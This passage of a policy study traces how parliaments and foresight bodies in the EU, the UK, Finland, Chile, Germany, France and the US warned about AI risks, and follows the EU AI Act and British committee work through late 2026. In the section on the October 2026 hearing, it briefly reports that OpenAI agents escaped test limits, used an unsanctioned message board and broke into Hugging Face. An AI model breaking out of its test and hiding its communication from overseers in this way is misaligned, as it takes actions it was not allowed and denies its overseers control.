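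Opponents of such duties made a serious argument that a developer can't foresee every use of a general model, so testing it as a medical device, a recruitment tool and an exam marker at once would be impossible. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare the exercise to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Supporters answered that exempting developers would merely pass the burden to their customers. The Dutch organisation ALLAI warned that excluding general-purpose systems could stifle innovation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). That is plausible if the customers are small European firms and the developers are large American ones.

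On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted its position, which would extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out the details. ChatGPT had been public for six days, but ambassadors had agreed on the text in November. Member states had therefore accepted the principle before the technology became a general political concern, though they had postponed the difficult work of deciding how the requirements would apply.

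The Parliament's position of June 2023 went further by proposing rules for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them. Those offering generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. ChatGPT had been released seven months earlier, so Tudorache and his colleagues could use examples from the news.

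In the final negotiations that autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and favoured codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European developers. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, had argued in July that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would decide the future of European AI. The compromise reached in December 2023 kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models.

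### The duties and the computing threshold

The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models alongside the categories based on use. A developer has duties for the model itself, and anyone who builds a high-risk system on it has further duties for that system. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it
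- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those that come with the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking their safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

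To identify these models before any harm occurred, legislators chose a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption, would reach that figure in about eleven and a half days.

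Training GPT-3, the model that exposed the gap in the Commission's proposal, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-3 would therefore not count as a systemic risk, although it exceeds the 10²³ operations that the Commission now uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

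Computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model can do. But it measures capability only indirectly. As methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from less computation, for example by training a small model on a larger one's answers. A model may also become more capable after training, when its operator gives it more time to reason or connects it to tools. To allow for this, the Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

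In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter singles out four systemic risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three years earlier AIDA had treated fears of AI surpassing human abilities as speculation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

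### Duties in force and duties postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a plan to simplify EU digital law. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay would affect software for analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. The Parliament and the Council amended the proposal, and the new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the changes.

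| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
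| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies use to show that they comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the extra time should let companies turn legal requirements into concrete procedures. The regulation also removed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, although governments must encourage them to do so. Legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to drop the registration of certain systems that providers themselves had judged not to be high-risk.

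Legislators also tightened the Act in one area. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general-purpose tool if users can easily and predictably get such images from it and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

Because of the postponement, the AI Act's rules are taking effect in the reverse of the order in which foresight bodies raised the risks. Chile's senators in 2019, TAB in 2020 and AIDA in 2022 all warned of discrimination by automated decisions, but EU companies have until December 2027 to meet the main rules against it. The duties for general-purpose models, which neither STOA nor AIDA had requested, already apply.

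No foresight body had a visible part in the 2026 changes. AIDA no longer existed, and the regulation came from the Commission's plan to reduce the burden on companies. STOA's deepfake study was five years old when legislators banned sexual images made without consent, and there is no sign that they relied on it. The panel was also partly occupied with other subjects. In June 2025 it held a summit with six large research organisations on how science could support Europe's competitiveness, according to the European Parliament.

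## The United Kingdom's select committees and Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

The UK left the EU more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so ministers and legislators in London could set their own rules for AI. At least eight parliamentary committees published reports on the subject between 2018 and 2026, although none was a committee for the future.

### A Parliament without a committee for the future

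The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is Britain's technology assessment office. Its analysts write short briefings, most of them four-page POSTnotes, for members of both houses. They interview researchers, companies and campaigners, send drafts to outside reviewers and make no recommendations. The House of Commons Library also briefs members, usually on subjects already before the House.

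Committees of members do the rest of the work. In the Commons, each departmental select committee scrutinises one ministry. Lords committees are organised by theme and can draw on peers with long professional careers, though peers are unelected. Joint committees have members from both houses. Any of these committees can take up AI, but none is responsible for identifying what the others have missed.

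The Scottish Parliament set up a separate body, Scotland's Futures Forum, in 2005 to help members think beyond the electoral term. The forum runs seminars and projects with outside partners, including some on accountability for automated decisions, but it does not examine bills. Much of the law that would govern AI, including data protection and product safety, is reserved to Westminster, so a member who learned of a risk at the forum could do little about it directly.

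Members of the UK Parliament have proposed a committee for the future at least twice. Lord Bird introduced a bill on the well-being of future generations that would have created a joint committee for future generations, but it never became law. The Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other select committees, studied national strategy in 2024 and reportedly favoured a committee for the future. A general election followed within weeks, and the new House of Commons did not set up such a committee.

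By convention, the government has two months to reply to committee reports from either house. The Lords also debates its committees' reports, sometimes long after they are published. The Liaison Committee questions the prime minister in person a few times a year, and in 2026 this questioning produced the fullest answer on AI that any committee received.

### The Lords committee of 2018 and its follow-up

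The Lords appointed a special committee on AI in June 2017 under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came out in April 2018, 55 months before ChatGPT. Members warned that systems trained on past data could repeat old prejudices, that a few large companies might monopolise data, and that criminals could use AI in cyberattacks. The committee was strictest about decisions on individuals. It argued that nobody should deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions, a test that a language model scoring benefit claims would fail today.

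The committee asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to consider whether existing law could settle who is liable when AI causes harm. It also proposed a voluntary code based on five principles. But it considered general AI legislation inappropriate at that stage and preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, and the government agreed. Later committees criticised this reliance on sector regulators, which had begun with Parliament's support.

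The committee said little about catastrophic risk. It focused on narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and treated machines with general abilities as a long way off. This view was common among experts in 2018, and France's parliamentary office had said much the same a year earlier.

Special Lords committees dissolve when they report, so the Lords Liaison Committee took up the subject again in December 2020. It warned the government against complacency and asked for a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and approve a five-year strategy. In its 2021 national strategy, the government promised to assess long-term AI safety and risks. It did not set up a Cabinet committee dedicated to AI until November 2026.

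In March 2022, the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee issued the most specific warning before ChatGPT. It studied how the police and courts used algorithms, for example to recognise faces or predict reoffending, and found that forces bought such tools with little scrutiny. It asked for a compulsory public register of these algorithms and a national body to certify them, but ministers rejected most of its proposals. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same problem in 2026.

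### POST's notes and horizon scans

POST covered the opacity of AI in an October 2020 POSTnote on interpretable machine learning. The note explained how models that people can inspect directly differ from those that need a second tool to approximate their reasoning, and why this matters in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. It came two years before ChatGPT and was technically more precise than most committee reports. In keeping with POST's role, it left members to decide whether to change the law.

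POST's notes on AI as a general technology came later, when ChatGPT was already widely known. POST published an explainer in December 2023 and a note on policy implications in January 2024, and its 2024 horizon scan included AI governance and ethics.

Parliamentary analysts report the disagreement over catastrophic AI risk without trying to settle it. *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. That description is fair and helps members question witnesses, but it does not tell them which witnesses are right.

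### The Commons inquiry that began before ChatGPT

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry into AI governance on 20 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's release. It planned to examine whether existing regulators could cope with AI, but its subject changed while it was taking evidence.

Its interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges, from bias and privacy to copyright, employment and open-source models. The last was the "existential challenge", the possibility that AI threatens human life. The committee did not judge how likely this was, but argued that governance should protect national security if there was any such possibility. It asked for a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, but the speech did not include one.

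According to a transcript published by the UK Parliament, a witness told a Commons committee that governments have difficulty planning for powerful AI models because investment reliably makes them more capable, but neither officials nor developers can tell beforehand what a new model will be able to do. A regulator that examines only particular uses of AI would discover those abilities after release.

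Ministers relied instead on promises from leading developers, who agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. The UK founded an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Six months later the Commons committee reported that this was not working as intended. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, it found that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

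The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, from May 2024, was still cautious about new law. According to the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it still considered regulation by sector the right approach but wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments failed. This was less than it had asked for nine months earlier, even though it had just found that a voluntary commitment was failing.

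### The Lords report on large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024), chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, published its report on large language models in February. It addressed catastrophic risk more clearly than any earlier committee had, because it gave timeframes for its judgments. The committee thought that catastrophes causing thousands of deaths in the UK were unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It thought an existential threat would almost certainly not appear in that time and was highly unlikely within a decade.

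The Lords' forecast can be checked because it covers three years, ending in February 2027, whereas the French parliamentary office had dismissed such fears over an undefined "medium term". No catastrophe on that scale has occurred in the UK. The committee's remark that nobody had seen warning signs of a rapid, uncontrollable rise in capabilities has held up less well, as the government's own testers concluded in November 2026.

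IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports that the committee thought public debate had focused too much on catastrophe and neglected closer dangers. The committee still supported mandatory safety tests, and it wanted safeguards against officials adopting the views of the companies they dealt with. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises its other requests, including that ministers settle the copyright dispute and study whether Britain should build its own language model.

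The committee expected the most immediate security risk to come from models that made existing crimes easier and cheaper, and it asked for faster work on cyber security, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation. This was a good forecast. In November 2026 the prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

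Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, nine months after publication, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). A new government had taken office in the meantime, so ministers were answering for a policy they had not made. Labour had promised in its first King's Speech to seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill.

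In December 2023 a special Lords committee on autonomous weapons asked the government to push for a ban on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Ministers replied by restating their existing policy that humans would keep control of British nuclear weapons.

### The AI Security Institute as a source of evidence

Labour renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the government, but Parliament increasingly depends on it because no parliamentary office could test a frontier model. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale and says ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

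Its tests give members measurements as well as opinions. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling in length every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend. Doubling every five months makes tasks about seven times longer in fourteen months, the time the Joint Committee on Human Rights took to produce its latest AI report.

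The AI Security Institute is a limited source for Parliament. It has no legal power to see a model, so its access depends on companies that could withdraw their cooperation, and this gives it reason to be careful about what it publishes. It also answers to ministers, so committees usually learn what it knows when a minister decides to publish it or its director appears as a witness. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as on a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

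The first arrangement also did not guarantee that advisers would be independent of industry. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Narayan why Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

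### The human rights committee's call for a regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has twelve members, six from each house, and belongs to no ministry. It considered itself well placed to examine a technology that spans so many fields. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026.

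The committee concentrated on harm that was already happening. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face recognition in public places. Such harm is hard to remedy because people often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and those who find out may be unable to learn why it produced its result.

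Much of the report is about who should bear responsibility. Many regulators deal with some part of AI, but no single body coordinates them. Large developers can use contracts to pass liability to the employers, hospitals or councils that deploy their systems, even though these organisations usually know less about the systems than the developers do. The committee wanted whoever can best prevent a harm to be responsible for it. Finland's researchers had proposed the same rule for driverless cars a decade earlier.

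Narayan favoured the opposite policy. In an April 2026 answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) wrote that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Like the sectoral approach proposed in Chile, this leaves a gap when the fault is in the model itself, because regulators of hospitals or banks cannot require the developer to fix it.

The committee made 20 recommendations, including an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong penalties. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers and ban systems that infer people's emotions. The harms were broadly the same as in 2018, but the committee went much further than the Lords had then because of eight years of experience with existing regulators.

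Catastrophic risk had little part in this case for legislation, but the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, separately proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. The day after the committee's report appeared, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government called it the wrong approach. The committee had asked for something more limited and easier to draft, and the attention Sobel's ban attracted may not have helped that request.

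The government had until 14 November to reply. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan had already said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Lawyers whom Breese consulted thought he overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. His argument also did not cover models trained abroad and used in Britain, which include all the leading ones.

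### The hearing of 13 October 2026

Over the summer, AI agents had escaped the limits of several tests. In July, OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Onwurah had asked in her letter whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were meanwhile calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

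The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, took up the subject. Its predecessor, the Business and Trade Committee, had been examining AI and jobs and heard evidence from three ministers in July (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Byrne wrote to Narayan in mid-September to ask about the government's approach to regulation. The reply (Narayan, 2026) said that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit them to any.

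For the hearing on 13 October, Byrne arranged the witnesses so that each panel had to answer the one before. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists them:

- Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, with the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving
- policy chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta
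- Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and two senior officials

Former employees explained why they had left frontier developers over safety, and the committee put their evidence directly to the companies. This gave members some of the inside knowledge that, as Demos Helsinki observed, only people close to a technology have. A longer inquiry opened the next day. In the notice announcing it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules they needed and said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. This is the chair's own summary, and he was arguing for new rules, but the officials' reported position matches what Narayan had written three weeks earlier.

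The day before the hearing, the government announced its own measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They included a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services. The upcoming hearing may have hastened the announcement, although the summer's incidents had given ministers enough reason to act.

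The committee decided to keep its inquiry open beyond a single report. It plans to publish short reports timed to influence decisions, track what ministers and companies promise, and return to questions they leave unanswered. The 2018 Lords committee could not do any of this after it dissolved.

### Ten gaps in the law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, published the first of these reports, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The committee wrote that frontier models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that the UK had no legislative framework for the models' safety. It identified ten gaps.

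| Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risk | No agreed definition of how much risk is too much |
| Access to models | The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model |
| Independent verification | Outsiders do not have to confirm a company's safety claims |
| Internal use, training and containment | Controls are too weak while a model is still inside the company |
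| Safety evidence before release | Developers need not first show that a model is safe |
| Incident reporting | Developers have no general duty to report serious incidents |
| Power to stop | No authority has adequate power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Irreversible release | Safeguards are too weak for models that nobody can recall |
| Liability and redress | People harmed by AI may struggle to obtain compensation |
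| Whistleblowers | Employees who reveal dangers have too little protection |

Three of the gaps exist because cooperation is voluntary. The committee pointed out that goodwill does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of an incident, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The last gap is the most serious. If the institute's testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen and the developer disagreed, the developer would decide whether to release it. A legal right of access would only let the government learn of the danger beforehand, so the committee also asked for a power to stop a release.

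The gap on internal use concerns dangers that arise before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered the incident. Companies also use unreleased models to help build the next ones, and a regulator that looks only at released products would not see that work.

Irreversible release concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. The committee noted that Chinese companies produce more and more of these models and that their low cost will speed adoption. A British power to stop deployment would do little to control a model that people around the world have already downloaded, but it could still prevent a hospital or an energy company from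 relying on that model.

The committee did not expect one law to close every gap and proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most adaptable, because Parliament would not have to predict the next kind of model. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a court or regulator would have to decide what a careful developer should have foreseen, when developers cannot tell what a new model will do.

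Parliament had already raised two of the gaps. The Lords asked about liability in 2018, and the Commons science committee reported the lack of access in May 2024, thirty months before *Guardrails for growth*. Byrne's committee was the first to propose legislation on the whole list, including the power to stop.

### What ministers have done since

The formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until mid-January 2027, but ministers have already answered parts of it.

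On 19 October, a month before the report, the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the clause much more broadly. In this reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions.

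Smith objected mainly because the government introduced the clause at the last stage where members could make substantial amendments, which left them almost no time to examine it. The complaint is fair, especially since the committees had spent years taking evidence on this question. The clause would partly close the gaps on access and stopping, but only for models that essential services use. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

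Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November and read aloud parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, with much uncertainty, that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also told him current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these would work on more powerful systems.

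The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced the Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

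Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed much of the committee's report, and the two are close on incident reporting and independent checks. Burnham, however, attributed his intervention to the institute, the companies and other leaders, and did not mention the committee as a source. His guardrails are aims for a negotiation, whereas Byrne's committee wanted British law to require most of the same things. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the guardrails, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that even some people in the laboratories wanted governments to intervene.

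A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whose department Byrne's committee oversees, rejected a British law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that no one country could pass such a law and that it might cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*.

### Late warnings or a government's choice

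The lack of an AI law may be partly because the committees warned too late about frontier AI. Before ChatGPT, no committee described a model that could do many tasks its developer had not planned for, and the first request for an AI bill came nine months after ChatGPT's release. The committees also gave inconsistent advice. The Lords advised against a general law in 2018, while the Commons science committee asked for a bill in 2023 and then, in 2024, asked only that the government be ready to legislate. Until August 2023, a minister who relied on existing regulators was following Parliament's advice.

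But late warnings can't explain the inaction that followed. Ministers have known since May 2024 that the institute could not access every model, and Parliament could have corrected that with a short statute. The EU settled its rules for general-purpose models in the same period, with the same technology and much the same warnings. The 2022 report on police algorithms was early and specific and named the remedy, but it still had little effect.

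The stronger explanation is that successive governments chose not to legislate, citing their desire for growth and their fear of losing access to foreign models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a coming bill on regulation for growth. Narayan told the human rights committee that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The fear of losing access has more substance, because the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a company that disliked British rules could sell elsewhere first.

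Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that allows a rough estimate of how much regulation limits access to AI models. Compared with the United States, 7 per cent of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, and the EU's rate was only four percentage points higher despite its stricter rules. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of other European laws, and a delay to one leading model could matter more than many delays to minor ones. Even so, it suggests that regulation modestly reduces access rather than cutting countries off.

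Reynolds's claim that no country can act alone is weaker still. Britain could address several of the ten gaps by itself, including protection for whistleblowers employed there, compensation for people harmed there, and a duty to report incidents that affect British systems. His own government's amendment to the cyber bill would, on Smith's reading, apply to developers anywhere in the world. Britain would need a convention to stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. The committee had asked for both a convention and domestic law, and ministers have so far taken up the convention.

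## Which warnings came early and which reached the law

British ministers knew by May 2024 that their own testers could not examine every frontier model, but they passed no law to change that. Germany's inquiry commission asked for no rules on general-purpose models in 2020 because its members had not understood what such models would do. Neither country wrote its own law on frontier AI, but a comparison of foresight bodies has to distinguish Germany's failure to anticipate the technology from Britain's failure to act on a known problem.

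Ten of the eleven bodies or groups below published something substantial on AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only Chile's Senate committee and the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) are strongly linked to a law. A minor publication may still have touched on the subject where an entry is "none known".

| Body | First substantial AI output | Risks named before ChatGPT | First treatment of general-purpose AI | First treatment of loss of control | Strongest documented link to a law |
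|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 2018 technology ranking | Lost driving jobs; deepfakes | 2021 meeting with GPT-3 characters | 2026 hearings, in passing | None on AI |
| Chile: Senate committee | 2019 strategy paper | Lost jobs; unfair and opaque decisions | None known | None known | 2021 constitutional amendment on brain activity |
| Newer futures committees | 2023 Montevideo summit | None known | 2023 summit | 2023 summit | None |
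| US: OTA (closed 1995) | 1985 chapter on AI research | Lost jobs; workplace surveillance; wrong official decisions | Closed too early | None known | 1988 Act on computer matching |
| US: GAO | 2018 assessment | Unfair decisions; deepfakes | 2024 assessment | None known | None |
| Germany: TAB | 2017 study of social bots | Manipulation; unfair decisions | 2023 study of ChatGPT | 2023, in a footnote | None |
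| Germany: inquiry commission | 2020 report | Effects on work, among others | None known | None known | 2021 law on works councils (weak) |
| France: OPECST | 2017 report | Unfair and opaque decisions | 2024 report | 2017, to dismiss it | None |
| EU: STOA | 2016 robotics study | Lost jobs; loss of privacy; deepfakes | None known before ChatGPT | None known | Chain of citations to the AI Act (weak) |
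| EU: AIDA | 2022 report | Surveillance; manipulation | None known | 2022, as speculation | Its chair co-led talks on the AI Act |
| UK: committees and POST | 2018 Lords report | Unfair and opaque decisions; cyberattack | 2023 interim report | 2023 interim report | None |

### The record on each kind of risk

Eight of the eleven warned about surveillance or unfair decisions, beginning with OTA in the 1980s. These warnings also have the best record of reaching the law. The 1988 Act covers part of the risk, and the EU AI Act covers much more. British police algorithms are the exception. A Lords committee gave a precise warning about them in 2022, but ministers rejected most of its remedies.

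Five bodies warned about AI's effect on jobs. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) lists employment alongside privacy, safety and civil liability among the risks in STOA's robotics study. The bodies usually recommended surveys, retraining and better forecasting, which seldom require legislation. Germany's 2021 law on works councils is the one exception.

Warnings about manipulation began with TAB's work on social bots in 2017. GAO, STOA, AIDA and the Finnish committee all took up deepfakes before ChatGPT. The EU now requires people to disclose them. The toughest American and European laws, however, ban fabricated sexual images, a narrower harm than the effects on voters and public debate that worried TAB and AIDA.

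The Lords committee of 2018 was almost the only body to warn about the use of AI for attacks, as it foresaw criminals using AI in cyberattacks. No body on the list is known to have warned before ChatGPT that AI might help someone make a pathogen. Loss of control came up twice in the early years, but neither mention was useful to legislators. Members of the European Parliament cut it from Mady Delvaux's draft resolution on robots, and the French rapporteurs raised superintelligence only to call it a myth.

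Nearly everyone failed to anticipate general-purpose AI. Finland is the odd case, because its committee invited Muskie and Saara, two characters created with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a meeting in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. According to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, members talked with them about the UN's 2030 Agenda for sustainable development, not about AI itself.

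The committee was working on AI at the time, and had asked 15 experts to write short articles for the survey it published in 2022. In Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*, a series of interviews with technology assessment bodies, the committee's adviser Maria Höyssä said that the articles ranged from health care to deepfakes and autonomous robots. As in Germany, the work was divided by AI's uses, so nobody was assigned to write about a model that could do all of them.

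### Three kinds of failure

Germany's commission and AIDA both missed general-purpose models, even though OpenAI had already published GPT-3. None of the bodies identified biological misuse as a risk before 2022. France's 2017 report compared the narrow tools of the day with a machine far beyond human ability, but overlooked the systems in between, which were the ones later built.

Other risks were visible, but the warnings were too general for an official to draft a clause from them. Examples include the Montevideo declaration on general AI and Delvaux's sentence about the survival of the species. Chile's 2019 paper explained how biased data leads to discrimination and then asked only for "regulations". Finland's committee in 2026 is the most frustrating example, because its experts had given it specific warnings.

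In the remaining cases the warning was clear, but nobody did enough, or anything at all. The Lords committee of 2022 asked for a public register of police algorithms, which would have been simple to draft. The Commons science committee reported in 2024 that the government's testers lacked access to some models. In 1987 OTA described the monitoring of office workers, but Congress never even required employers to notify them.

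Only the first two failures count against a body's foresight. Governments and their parliamentary majorities are mainly responsible for the third. Ministers have an interest in obscuring this distinction, because they can excuse inaction by calling a warning vague. Britain experienced all three failures between the Lords report of 2018 and the MPs' list of ten gaps in 2026.

### Three ways to have influence

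Foresight bodies may matter in other ways even if few of their reports lead to laws. Koskimaa and Raunio looked for these in Finland, using 18 interviews from 2019 to 2021 with senior officials and people in and around the committee. They describe three mechanisms but do not claim to have measured their strength.

First, a committee can bring more people into foresight and keep them there. Because party discipline is weak on Finland's committee, researchers, charities and companies can help it without taking sides. These contacts grew into a wider network, which the government formalised in 2005. Chile is the closest match for AI. Two academics who had led the drafting of the senators' paper joined the ministry's expert committee after the senators presented the paper, according to the decree containing the national AI policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's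 *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021).

The second mechanism is accountability. The Finnish committee's public reply to the government's Report on the Future makes it harder for ministers to keep their assumptions private. Britain has no such report, but the Liaison Committee's session with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 had a similar effect. Burnham read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, which put the fears of the government's own testers on the parliamentary record. The weakness of the British version is that he chose which parts to read.

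The third mechanism is public participation. In 2013 Finland's committee used an online platform to gather citizens' ideas for a law on off-road traffic, whereas the Eduskunta's ordinary committees keep their work secret. The nearest case for AI is again Chile, where the senators' group proposed a national consultation. More than 8,000 people took part in preparing the ministry's policy, and 209 people and organisations commented on the draft. The ministry may well have consulted the public on its own initiative, and nobody has shown that such participation changed an AI law.

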